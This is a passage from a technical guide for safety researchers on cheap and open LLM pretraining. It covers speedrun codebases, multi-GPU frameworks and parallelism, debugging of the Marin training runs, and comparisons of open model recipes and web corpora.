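A training run can be shortened by performing fewer operations or by performing them faster. Jordan's figures for modded-nanogpt up to early 2025 let us roughly separate the two. The time fell from 45 minutes to 3, a factor of 15, while the training text fell from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7. If the compute per token stayed about the same, nearly all the gain came from needing less text, and only about a factor of 1.1 from processing it faster. The estimate is crude because contestants also changed the architecture. The comparison also starts from llm.c, which Karpathy had already optimized heavily.

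Throughput mattered more in nanochat. Between the 3.04-hour and 2.02-hour records, both with 24-layer models, the number of training tokens fell by about 21% and the time per token by about 16%. The 8-bit arithmetic probably explains much of the drop in time per token.

METR cites two analyses of the longer period since 2019, by Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach. Both estimate that the FLOP needed for a GPT-2-grade model fell by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year, but their totals differ widely. Whitfill estimates a 707-fold speedup on fixed hardware, including gains from faster number formats and attention code, while Gundlach estimates a roughly 75-fold reduction in cost. The annual FLOP figure is therefore safer to use.

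### Why a record may not carry over

Some speedrun techniques have worked in much larger models. Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large open-weight models, were trained with Muon. Jordan also scaled the October 2024 version of the speedrun up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages. His run cost $233, while Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. At 124 million parameters, the same code was about 3.5 times as fast as its baseline. The two comparisons use different targets, but they suggest that most of the gain remained at twelve times the size.

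Jordan concedes that other methods probably won't scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as a cap on its output scores. Ordinary settings can also fail to carry over to larger models. Karpathy tuned nanochat's batch size on a 12-layer model and later found that a 26-layer model did better with a batch twice as large.

Short runs can also lead researchers to reject methods that would help in long ones. djdumpling's group tried four optimizers that build up slow-moving averages, and about 1,500 steps was too short for any of them to help. Several architecture changes made each step faster, but recompiling the program cancelled out the time saved. Run times also depend on the hardware. The group measured 85.9 seconds for a record that stood at about 81.8 seconds on the official hardware.

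An outsider should therefore be somewhat wary of the fastest program. Records in modded-nanogpt now rely on unusual components, such as a table that stores information about pairs of adjacent tokens, and a study of how models memorize text might measure that table instead. Mistakes are also harder to notice in heavily optimized code. METR describes an attention window setting that the compiled program silently ignored for months until an AI agent noticed. For most experiments, an older and plainer version is a better choice even though it takes some minutes longer to train, as long as every arm uses the same one.

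Running many cheap experiments does not make up for careless comparisons. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents made about 10,000 runs on a version of the contest that counts steps and allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings. They lowered the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930, using about 14,000 chip-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $42,000, roughly as much as training GPT-2 cost in 2019. The agents sometimes tested a new optimizer without retuning the learning rate and may have discarded good ideas as a result. One agent also stopped runs before the learning rate had finished decaying.

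### What a GPT-2-grade model is good for

Karpathy compares talking to his speedrun model to talking to a kindergartener. Such a model is still useful for studying what it can already do, such as predicting or repeating text. Liu and colleagues studied midtraining with models as small as 70 million parameters, and Feng and colleagues studied the timing of data mainly at 135 million parameters. Both measured loss, which changes with the training data even in models too weak to answer questions.

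These codebases suit studies of training dynamics, meaning what a model learns and in what order, because a researcher can save checkpoints throughout a run and repeat the run with other random seeds, which few can afford at larger sizes. Memorization is another reasonable subject, because a researcher can insert known passages and test whether the model completes them. However, the number of repetitions needed for memorization may not carry over to larger runs. The 24-layer model in nanochat's first record trained on about 8.8 billion tokens, so a passage repeated 100 times makes up a much larger share of its training than it would in a run of trillions. Some effects are also absent at this size. In Pythia, the link between how often a term appeared in the data and how well the model answered questions about it emerged only at 2.8 billion parameters.

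A cheap run can also test a data filter before anyone pays for a larger one. If one token in a thousand concerns the unwanted subject, 8.8 billion tokens contain about 8.8 million on it. A model trained on the filtered data should predict held-out text on that subject noticeably worse than a model trained on the unfiltered data, and other text about equally well. This comparison can reveal a filter that misses most of its target or removes text on a related subject. Removing documents also moves every later document earlier in training, and Karpathy found that reordering nanochat's shards alone changed the CORE score. A fair baseline therefore removes the same number of unrelated documents from the same places.

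CORE is a poor way to detect a small drop in general ability. Given the spread of the seven runs above, reliably detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 17 runs per arm, or about $1,600 for two arms at $48 a run. The loss varies much less between identical runs, so it is the better first check.

Safety researchers can use speedruns more directly, to measure how much AI systems can speed up AI research. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests whether an agent given the code for one record can reproduce the next, with or without hints, across 19 such steps. METR examined the four modded-nanogpt records credited partly to AI agents by April 2026. It judged the ideas shallow to moderate in depth, but no shallower than recent human ones, and it could not tell how many attempts had failed or how much humans had helped. The evidence from nanochat is stronger in one respect, because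 Karpathy attributes the whole improvement from 2.02 to 1.80 hours to changes that an automated system found on a 12-layer model and that also worked at 24 layers.

Teaching needs even less equipment. Thomas (2026) reports in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 29* that he trained a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 in 48 hours on one gaming graphics card. But such hardware soon reaches its limits. *nanochat d24 base champion*, a 24-layer model trained on a 12-gigabyte consumer card, reached only 59% of GPT-2's CORE score.

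GPT-2-grade models are too weak to test many of the safety questions about pretraining interventions. If a model trained on unfiltered data can only guess on a hard biology test, a model trained on filtered data cannot do noticeably worse, so equal scores don't show whether the filter worked. A small model can learn to refuse, but if it could not have given useful instructions anyway, its refusals don't show whether the same training would restrain a capable model. Deception and the pursuit of long-term goals are even harder to study with these models, because testing for them requires a model that can follow a plan over many steps.

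## Frameworks for training on many GPUs

Many safety questions that researchers can't study with a GPT-2-grade model require one with several billion parameters, which doesn't fit in one GPU's memory during training. Nanochat can give every GPU a copy of the weights and split only the text between GPUs. Larger runs need a framework, a software library that can also split the model.

### Sixteen bytes per parameter

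With the Adam optimizer and the usual mix of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, training takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, according to Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*. For a model with 7 billion parameters, that comes to 112 gigabytes:

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the calculations (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradient (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
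| Precise master copy of the weight (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Adam's two running averages (32-bit) | 8 | 56 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, which must also hold activations, the intermediate results used to compute the corrections. A framework can discard some activations and recompute them later. In one test in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), full recomputation lowered peak memory use by about a quarter and speed by about a fifth.

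Training on a single GPU would also be slow. The page for Ai2's *OLMo-core*, the framework behind the Olmo models, reports 10,000 tokens a second per H100 for a 7-billion-parameter model. At that rate, training on 20 tokens per parameter, or 140 billion tokens, would take one H100 162 days, even if the model fit in its memory. It would take 64 H100s about two and a half days.

### Dividing the work

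In data parallelism, every GPU holds the whole model and processes a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the 112 gigabytes of memory needed on each GPU.

Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) gives each GPU only a slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. The GPUs gather a layer's full weights from one another before computing it, then discard the copies afterwards. They gather the weights again for the backward pass, combine the gradients, and send each slice of the result to the GPU that updates the matching weights. With eight GPUs, each stores 14 gigabytes plus the layer in use. Ai2 trained the Olmo 3 models this way.

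Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across GPUs. Every GPU in a group receives the same tokens, multiplies them by its own part of the matrix, and exchanges partial results with the others. Because this happens inside every layer, the GPUs need very fast connections.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers. The first GPU processes a small part of the batch, passes the result to the second and starts on the next part. Gradients then pass back through the GPUs in reverse order. Some GPUs sit idle at the start of each batch, before work reaches them, and at the end, after they finish their share.

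Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, in which many layers contain a pool of separate networks called experts. It works in four steps:

1. A small learned router scores the experts for each token and picks the best few.
2. The framework sends the token's vector to the GPUs that hold those experts.
3. Each chosen expert processes the vector.
4. The results return to the original GPU, which adds them up using the router's weights.

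output = sum over the chosen experts of (router weight × expert's result)

When a model routes each token to four of its 128 experts, the token uses about 3% of the experts, but all 128 take up memory. FSDP is inefficient here because the GPUs keep gathering expert weights that most tokens don't use. In a 360-billion-parameter design from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford, about 97% of the weights were in the experts. Wojdyla reports that expert parallelism let the project train a 535-billion-parameter model instead, still using about 23 billion parameters per token. The run achieved 21.5% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. The software dropped 3.4% of token-to-expert assignments because each expert had a fixed capacity.

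### What changed in Olmo-core 3

Ai2 released version 3 of its Olmo-core framework on 1 October 2026 (Wiggers, 2026, *Introducing Olmo-core 3*). The release adds a separate system for mixture-of-experts models. This system keeps the expert weights in place and moves the token vectors instead. It combines expert and pipeline parallelism with ordinary data parallelism and divides the optimizer state among the GPUs.

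Tao and colleagues compared the old and new systems on an eight-layer model. As they added experts, the useful work per token barely changed, but the old system slowed down while the new one kept most of its speed. The systems differed in several components, so the test doesn't show which of them helped. In larger tests, the new system ran models of up to 1.2 trillion parameters on 512 GPUs. These tests measured speed with random routing, which spreads tokens more evenly than a trained router usually does, so real training may be slower.

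The new checkpoint format may matter more than the speed to an outside researcher training a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). The format records where each saved piece belongs in the full model, so a run can resume on a different number of GPUs. A small team could then start its own training run from a checkpoint saved on a much larger cluster.

### The main frameworks

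| | Megatron-LM | Olmo-core | Levanter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Nvidia | Ai2 | Marin |
| Hardware | Nvidia GPUs | Nvidia GPUs | Google TPUs and GPUs |
| Example of a large run | BLOOM, 176B, on a version combined with Microsoft's DeepSpeed | Olmo 3, 32B | Marin 32B; the project has since trained a 535B model on its wider software stack |
| Help with changing the data | Nvidia publishes some data and pipelines for its own models | Olmo 3's exact data mixes are public, and each model size has its own script | Researchers set each dataset's share, and Marin has changed the mix mid-run |
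| Mixture-of-experts models | Yes | Yes, much faster since version 3 | Yes, in Marin's wider stack |

All three frameworks show signs of maintenance in 2026. The package page for Marin's *Levanter* lists a development build numbered for 29 May. The Decoder's *With Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, Nvidia reveals what really goes into* describes Nvidia's release of training pipelines for a recent model on Megatron-Bridge, a related library. Olmo-core is the newest release, but its long-term upkeep is less certain. The technical report lists five of its eleven authors, including the primary developer, as having done the work "while at" Ai2, which suggests they have left.

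Four other frameworks are well known. EleutherAI used its GPT-NeoX framework to train the 20-billion-parameter model of the same name and the Pythia suite, so the framework has a strong record in research on training. TorchTitan comes from the PyTorch team, Nanotron from Hugging Face and LitGPT from Lightning AI. Before choosing one of these, a team should check when it was last released and whether its example scripts still run on current chips.

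Changing the data is usually easier than changing the objective. Sam and colleagues' rewritten web pages, refusals and warning tags were all text, so interventions like theirs need little or no change to the framework. A new objective requires editing the loss calculation. Under pipeline parallelism, only the GPUs with the last layers have the model's predictions, so an objective that also uses results from earlier layers takes more work.

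### The loss spikes in Marin 32B

Marin's retrospective on its 32-billion-parameter model documents an instability that nearly ended the run. The team had scaled up the recipe for its 8-billion-parameter model, using Meta's Llama architecture. The loss fell as expected for about 70,000 steps, but it spiked much more often than in the smaller run, recovering quickly each time. Some outside observers thought the spikes were acceptable, and others told the team the run would fail.

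The logs gave some warning. The update norm (the overall size of the optimizer's change to the weights) jumped first, then the gradient norm, then the loss. The gradient norm was normally around 0.2. The team tried these fixes:

| Step | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56,400 | Lower the limit on the gradient norm from 1.0 to 0.2 | Spikes continued |
| 72,200 | Limit updates more than two standard deviations above the recent average | Spikes continued, perhaps less severely |
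| Before 80,000 | Skip such updates entirely | Spikes continued |
| 80,000 | Restart with a rebuilt optimizer state | A few thousand stable steps, then more spikes |
| 80,000 | Replace the AdamW optimizer with Muon | The loss eventually began to climb |
| 80,000 | Add QK-Norm to attention | Spikes disappeared |

The team also accidentally turned off the limit on updates for some of the steps between 74,000 and 80,000, which may have made things worse.

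Attention compares a query vector from one token with a key vector from another to determine how much the first should draw on the second. If these vectors grow very large, a few comparisons can dominate and make training unstable. QK-Norm addresses this by rescaling both vectors before the comparison. Marin switched to the Qwen3 architecture, which keeps the same dimensions but adds QK-Norm, and loaded the weights from step 80,000. The loss rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps.

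This is good evidence that the problem was in attention, though better settings might also have solved it. Marin's 8B run and a 70B trial had been stable without QK-Norm, and Meta seems to have trained much larger Llama 3 models without it.

If one run in a controlled experiment needed a fix partway through training, every other run would need the same fix at the same step, so it is safer to start with an architecture that already includes QK-Norm, as Olmo 3 does.

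### Failures that are harder to see

Later in the same run, near step 190,000, the training loss moved to a new level and stayed there, while the loss on held-out text didn't change. That pointed to the order of the data. To shuffle a dataset of N items cheaply, Marin's data loader had used the formula

new position = (a × old position + b) mod N

This visits every item once, but if *a* is very small or very large and the data isn't already mixed, long stretches of training can come from related text. A researcher testing a data filter could easily mistake the effect of such a stretch for an effect of the filter. Marin switched to a Feistel shuffle, which scrambles the positions more thoroughly.

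The same stage of training also included test questions from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Marin had changed its code to exclude the file, but the cluster still had an older cached copy. The contamination unexpectedly lowered the model's score. The model had seen the questions without the calculation tags that the standard test includes, and under the standard prompt it scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model. Marin went back to step 160,000 and repeated the stage with cleaner maths data and the new shuffle, which raised the score from 54.7 to 69.1. A cached copy could also undo a safety filter unnoticed, and searching the text that the loader reads can help catch this.

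Other bugs leave different traces in the logs:

| Symptom | Run | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss slowly rises while the learning rate falls | Marin 8B | The output layer's weights kept growing |
| Loss falls on some test text and rises on other text | Marin 8B | Some test passages ended in a space, unlike the training text |
| Averaged weights do hardly better than the current ones | Marin 8B | The code had the direction of the average wrong |
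| The output layer's norm collapses in about one step in 10,000, in one run in ten | Preparation for Marin 535B | A calculation split across GPUs gave wrong results |
| Some experts receive no tokens and the model stops improving | Arcee's Trinity Large | The balancing method corrected large and small imbalances by the same amount |

Marin first responded to the slow rise in loss by resetting the optimizer and removing weight decay, but neither helped. The team found the cause only after logging the norms in detail, and then fixed it with z-loss, a small penalty that discourages extreme output scores. The team discovered the rare collapse before the 535B run because they spent the month before launch using the hardware heavily and looking through plots by hand (Dial, 2026, *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*).

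Mixture-of-experts models can fail in more ways than dense models because they have routers. Arcee, a start-up under time pressure, introduced a new balancing method and five other fixes at once, according to The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital*. The run then stayed stable, but nobody can tell which changes were necessary. Tao and colleagues describe a subtler failure, in which the router learns to lower its balancing penalty while the real imbalance grows. Researchers should therefore log how many tokens each expert receives as well as the penalty. Dense models avoid these router failures, so they are easier to use in a comparison.

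### A tested recipe or a faster framework

A safety team is usually better off with a framework that already has a tested recipe, and the fastest framework is rarely the best choice, as with speedrun code.

A training recipe can be moved to another framework, but it takes a lot of work. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers retrained Ai2's model with MaxText, Google's framework for its own TPU chips. They converted Ai2's initial weights, checked that both versions gave nearly the same predictions, and reproduced the tokenization, the shuffle and a filter for repetitive text. Held-out tests revealed a data-loader bug that had made the new version seem better than the original by causing it to memorize text. The final run matched Ai2's loss curve over 5.93 trillion tokens, but the engineers were specialists and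 had an unusually well-documented model to check against.

The Google team estimates that its performance work saved roughly a third of the compute, which is a lot for a run of that length. The 140-billion-token run above takes about 3,900 GPU-hours. Cutting that by a third would save about $3,900 at $3 per GPU-hour, probably less than the engineering time would cost.

A training recipe is only well tested for roughly the size and schedule that someone has already run. Marin 32B is the clearest example. The team used a framework it knew well and a recipe that had worked at 8 billion parameters, but the recipe failed at 32 billion. Even the 8B recipe had a problem with the output layer that appeared only when the team lowered the learning rate further than before.

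Marin was more cautious with its 535B model. Two earlier mixture-of-experts runs had finished within 1% of their predicted loss and without spikes, and Dial says any major departure from their design had to offer a larger benefit to justify the risk. Speed still heavily influenced the design because the team had a fixed set of chips and a December deadline. Speed also led Ai2 to replace its older system for mixture-of-experts models, which was too slow to be practical at large sizes. Speed should probably decide the choice of framework only when the slower one can't finish the experiment in time.

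Ai2 trained Olmo 3 7B with a cosine schedule, so researchers who branch from a late checkpoint face the problem of re-warming the learning rate. Marin 32B is easier to branch from because it had a long phase at a constant learning rate, but only its checkpoints from after step 80,000 include QK-Norm.

Before starting a full run, a team can load a published checkpoint, train for a few hundred steps without changing anything, and compare the loss with the original log. When Google's engineers did this with their own run, on the same framework, the difference was 0.000 at every step. The losses may differ slightly on different hardware, but a steady gap probably means that the data order, the optimizer state or a setting is wrong.

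## Fully open recipes and the organizations behind them

Few organizations publish a complete, tested recipe for training a language model. Ai2 and Marin offer the most to outsiders who want to modify one. An institute in Abu Dhabi, a group of Swiss public institutions, Hugging Face and EleutherAI have also published much or all of what someone would need to repeat their training runs.

Whoever adopts an open recipe doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind it. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) gives an internal estimate that exploratory work takes up 82% of a training effort in some cases. At that share, the experiments cost more than four times as much as the final run.

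### Olmo 3, Olmo Hybrid and Olmicro

The 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 trained on 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage, and the 32-billion-parameter version trained on 5.5 trillion. Every stage is public, so a researcher can, for example, change the midtraining data and reuse everything before and after that stage.

Ai2 trained three kinds of model from the base models. The Instruct models give quick answers, the Think models reason at length, and the RL Zero models were made by applying reinforcement learning directly to the 7-billion-parameter base model. RL Zero is useful for tracing a behavior back to pretraining because the models aren't trained to imitate worked answers before reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues released separate series of RL Zero checkpoints for maths, code, instruction following and general chat.

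Repeating the post-training in full can be expensive. Ai2 made Olmo 3.1 Think, released in December 2025, by continuing the 32-billion-parameter model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. The extra training added more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, so a researcher who shortens this stage to save money may end up with a noticeably different assistant.

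The choice of base model also depends on the subject of the experiment. Ai2 tested Olmo 3 against Marin's 32-billion-parameter model and the Swiss Apertus model:

| Test | Olmo 3 32B | Marin 32B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 80.5 | 69.1 | 63.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 66.5 | 52.3 | 32.5 |
| Science and technical subjects (MMLU STEM) | 70.8 | 68.4 | 57.8 |
| Medical exam questions (MedQA) | 53.8 | 60.8 | 52.4 |
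| Medical entrance exams (MedMCQA) | 57.6 | 61.8 | 55.9 |

Olmo 3 is clearly the better starting point for a study of code. For a study that removes biological knowledge, Marin's recipe may be better, since its model does better on medical questions, suggesting that it has more such knowledge to remove. Medical questions are only a rough guide to knowledge of dangerous biology, so a researcher should first test the unaltered model on questions about the specific knowledge to be removed.

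Ai2 publishes intermediate checkpoints under names that record where they come from. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the page for an older 1-billion-parameter model, shows how to load one:

```
AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "allenai/OLMo-2-0425-1B-early-training",
    revision="stage1-step20000-tokens42B")
```

This command loads only the model's weights, as they were after 20,000 steps and 42 billion tokens of the first training stage. The weights are enough to evaluate the model at that point, but properly branching a new training run from it also requires the optimizer state.

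Olmo Hybrid, from March 2026, is a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces some of the attention layers with linear recurrent layers. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, whereas a recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far. According to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, recent Qwen, Kimi, Granite and Nemotron models combine the two types of layer in similar ways. Ai2 says the hybrid design needed about half as much training data in some cases.

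Ai2 (2026) says in its March newsletter that the release includes all weights, intermediate checkpoints and training code. Researchers can change most settings of the official training script from the command line. Ai2's *OLMo Hybrid 7B* gives the example of adding `--train_module.optim.lr=3e-4` to set a new learning rate.

The comparison between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 shows that part of a ranking measured at the end of the main training stage can reverse later. At that point, the hybrid trailed Olmo 3 on question answering. After midtraining, Ai2 found it ahead in every main category, and it kept most of that lead after the extension to longer documents.

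The Olmicro suite followed on 30 November 2026, with five hybrid models from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters that share an architecture and recipe. Ai2 released checkpoints from throughout training, along with the code, logs, evaluation results and some shorter architecture experiments. Ai2 suggests branching from the checkpoints to test a different recipe, which is what a pretraining intervention requires.

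Olmicro is probably the best starting point for most outside researchers. Its models are small enough to retrain and much closer to current designs than Pythia's. Its main limitation is that its largest model is just below the 2.8 billion parameters at which Pythia's accuracy began to correlate with how often terms appeared in the data. Newer recipes produce more capable small models, so this effect may appear at a smaller size in Olmicro, but that still needs to be tested.

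### Marin's 8B, 32B and Snowball models

David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin at Stanford in 2024. The project now belongs to Open Athena, a nonprofit that employs all of Marin's full-time engineers. Marin publishes its weights, checkpoints, data recipes and code. It also shares its experiment plans, mistakes and discussions on GitHub while runs are in progress, so outsiders can see which settings the team chose and why.

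*Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that Marin's first model, with 8 billion parameters, matched or exceeded Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 16 of 19 tests. It trained on 12.75 trillion tokens, or about 1,600 per parameter, which is in the range of commercial models. But it is hard to use as a clean baseline because its training phases weren't planned in advance. Marin lowered the learning rate between 3.78 trillion and 4.78 trillion tokens, intending to finish. When more computing time became available, the team raised the rate again, switched to a different web dataset and continued to 11.1 trillion tokens before lowering the rate a second time.

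That history is a documented case of re-warming a model at a useful size. A researcher who wants a conventional run would do better with a different run, or with only one phase of this one.

Marin 32B trained on about 6.4 trillion tokens. In *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025), the team recalls that one researcher kept the run going through the summer, partly on chips that Google could take back at any time. The base model still beat Google's Gemma 3 27B on 24 of 42 tests. The run had loss spikes, however, and following its recipe exactly means changing the architecture at step 80,000.

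Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models. A trial model had 129 billion parameters and used 16 billion per token. In theory, it needed 6.7 times less compute than Marin's dense recipe to reach the same result, but on the actual chips the gain was 3.6 times. Marin's next model, Snowball, has 67 billion parameters and uses 2 billion per token. Marin trained it on 10 trillion tokens and released it on 29 October 2026.

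*Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that the Snowball base model beats Marin 32B on the tests Marin published with the older model, using about a tenth of the compute. The data and much else changed between the two models, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new architecture alone. In Marin's own evaluations, the post-trained Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Feuer attributes this gap partly to a shortage of public data for reinforcement learning; companies can buy such data from brokers.

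Snowball has an unusual advantage for safety work because Marin also built its post-training code and data in the open, so outsiders can study how a change in pretraining affects the finished assistant.

### The 535-billion-parameter run

In August 2026 Marin began its largest run, a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token. It finished pretraining on 5 November after 18 trillion tokens. By the six-operations rule, that took

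6 × 23 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Attention adds somewhat to that figure.

The Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, the family foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, paid for the compute. Marin received 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips in July and had to move its entire software stack from Google's TPUs. Dial describes a plan of about 25 days for preparation, 80 for training and 15 in reserve. The run took roughly the planned 80 days, or about 1.5 million GPU-hours, and ended almost four weeks before the public target of 1 December.

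A December deadline influenced the model's design. Each week, the team asked whether another week of tuning would produce a better model by then than starting the training run immediately. Within a layer, the final model routes each token to 8 of 384 experts, plus two that every token uses. Training began with passages of about 4,000 tokens, which the team later extended to 16,000 and then 65,000.

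One check the team made in the month before launch would be worth copying in a much smaller experiment. They had applied a new optimizer to the table that turns tokens into vectors. At the chosen learning rate, the largest jump in that table's gradient was about 6 times the median, which looked harmless. Raising the rate by only 20% produced jumps of about 60 times the median, so the team went back to the ordinary optimizer for that table. They would have missed this sensitivity if they had tested only the planned settings.

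Before the run had gone far, Marin also published a prediction of the model's final score on Paloma, a collection of held-out text. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) says the prediction came from runs 300 times smaller. Two weeks into training, Hall reported that the loss was following the forecast. Public forecasts make it harder to explain away a bad result. However, this one is not a pure test of the forecasting method, because Marin reserved the right to improve the model during the run and did change the data mix.

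Open Athena calls this the largest open and live training run in history. That is true of the number of parameters among the models here, but Apertus used more compute:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin Snowball | 2 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| SmolLM3 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Marin 8B | 8 billion | 12.75 trillion | 6.1 × 10²³ |
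| Olmo 3 32B (main stage) | 32 billion | 5.5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 32B | 32 billion | 6.4 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Few outsiders will be able to alter the 535B run. Repeating only its last tenth would take 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, twice as much as Snowball's whole pretraining. Training on an extra billion tokens would take only about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the GPUs would still have to hold all 535 billion parameters. Marin's main optimizer keeps one running average per parameter instead of Adam's two, so the training state takes about 12 bytes per parameter, or 6.4 terabytes. That would fill the memory of 80 H100s, not counting activations.

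The learning-rate schedule adds a smaller difficulty. After a brief warmup, the rate falls linearly to 5% of its peak, so there is no long constant phase to branch from. An outsider with enough chips could still resume partway through the run and follow the original schedule to the end.

The run is more useful to most researchers as a record, because they can search the logs for the first sign of an instability or measure how a behavior develops across checkpoints without training anything. Marin also intended the base model for its own and others' work on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

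### K2 Horizon: promised and released

On 3 September 2026 the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), part of Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, announced six models called K2 Horizon. Four are dense models with 0.9, 3.7, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are mixture-of-experts models. One has 36 billion parameters and uses 4 billion per token, and the other has 375 billion and uses 23 billion per token, the same number as Marin's.

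MBZUAI (2026) described every model as fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology, but in September the download pages did not yet offer all of these. IFM wrote on *K2 Horizon MoVA 36B A4B* that it had released the final checkpoint and that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". The page for the dense 32-billion-parameter model, *K2 Horizon 32B FP8*, offered only a checkpoint from the first stage of its final training.

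Until IFM releases the rest of what it has promised, these models are only open-weight. Researchers can fine-tune them but can't rerun their pretraining with one subject left out of the data. If IFM does release the rest, the family would make it easier to see whether an effect grows or shrinks with model size, because its members share an architecture and training method, and all but the smallest share a vocabulary.

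IFM released the complete training data and training history for its previous model, *K2-V2* (2025), which is some reason to expect it to follow through. At 70 billion parameters, *K2-V2* is too large for most outsiders to retrain, but they can already search its data and continue its training.

### Apertus, SmolLM and EleutherAI

Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built the Apertus language models with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released them in September 2025. The models have 8 billion or 70 billion parameters and were trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. The developers excluded web pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, even if the pages had been collected before the owners opted out.

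Apertus already includes a pretraining intervention. Its training objective leaves a small share of tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to predict every word of a passage and is less likely to reproduce it verbatim. This makes Apertus a poor baseline for studying ordinary memorization. It also shows that a public body will accept a changed objective in a very large run. But no matching 70-billion-parameter model was trained with the normal objective, so the large run alone can't show how much the change helped.

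Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models, makes the SmolLM family of small models. SmolLM3, released in July 2025, has 3 billion parameters and was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens. Hugging Face published the model's data mix, settings and intermediate checkpoints. The learning rate stayed constant for about 90% of the run, which makes SmolLM3 one of the easier models to branch new training runs from. The older SmolLM2 family includes models of 135 million and 360 million parameters for tests that need less compute.

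EleutherAI, the group behind Pythia, has recently worked on legally safer training data. Its Common Pile is an 8-terabyte collection of text that is in the public domain or under open licenses. To show that such text is enough for a useful model, EleutherAI trained two 7-billion-parameter models on it, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The collection suits researchers whose institutions won't let them redistribute copyrighted web pages. EleutherAI also took part in *Deep Ignorance*, whose models trained on filtered and unfiltered data are public, so others can test them without paying to train their own.

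### Open corpora and Nvidia's share of them

A researcher can also take the code from one project and the data from another. Four large collections of English web text are the usual choices:

| Corpus | Maker | Size in tokens | How the makers chose the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline | A group of universities and companies | About 4 trillion | A classifier picked pages resembling good explanations and answers |
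| FineWeb | Hugging Face | 15 trillion | Rules removed low-quality pages; a smaller educational version used a classifier |
| Dolma 3 | Ai2 | About 6 trillion | Web pages, scientific papers and code in a tested mix |
| Nemotron-CC | Nvidia | 6.3 trillion | Several classifiers, plus 1.9 trillion tokens that language models rewrote or generated |

DCLM is the most convenient for testing a filter. Its release also includes the raw pool of 240 trillion tokens, along with fixed training code and settings for models from about 400 million to 7 billion parameters. Participants change only the data, so any difference in the result should come from their selection. Dolma 3 is the natural choice for anyone using Olmo's recipe. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* gives the same 6-trillion-token figure and notes that Dolma 3 includes scientific papers, which matter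 for a study of technical knowledge.

All four of these collections draw heavily on Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so finding the same effect with both DCLM and FineWeb does not amount to two independent tests. The choice of quality filter can also affect results. Selecting pages for educational value probably raises the share of biology and chemistry, and a filter for dangerous science would then remove a larger share of the corpus than of ordinary web text.

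Nvidia is the main corporate comparison. Besides the weights of its Nemotron models, it publishes recipes and trillions of tokens of training data, far more than most companies do. Its stated policy for Nemotron 3 is to release the data it has the right to redistribute, so outsiders can train a similar model but can't reproduce the exact run or prove that a given text wasn't used in it.

Nonprofits also train models on Nvidia's data. Marin switched to Nemotron-CC for the later part of its 8B run and built its 32B data mix around it. A data filter for either recipe therefore also has to cover Nvidia's synthetic text.

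### Matching a release to an experiment

| Experiment | Sensible starting point | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How an effect changes with model size, on a small budget | Olmicro | Stops at 2.7 billion parameters |
| Removing a subject from all of pretraining | DCLM's code and data, or Olmo 3 7B's recipe | The second needs a much shorter run to be affordable |
| Changing the midtraining data | Olmo 3 7B | The learning rate is already low at the end of the main stage |
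| Branching late in a long run | SmolLM3 | Check for optimizer state |
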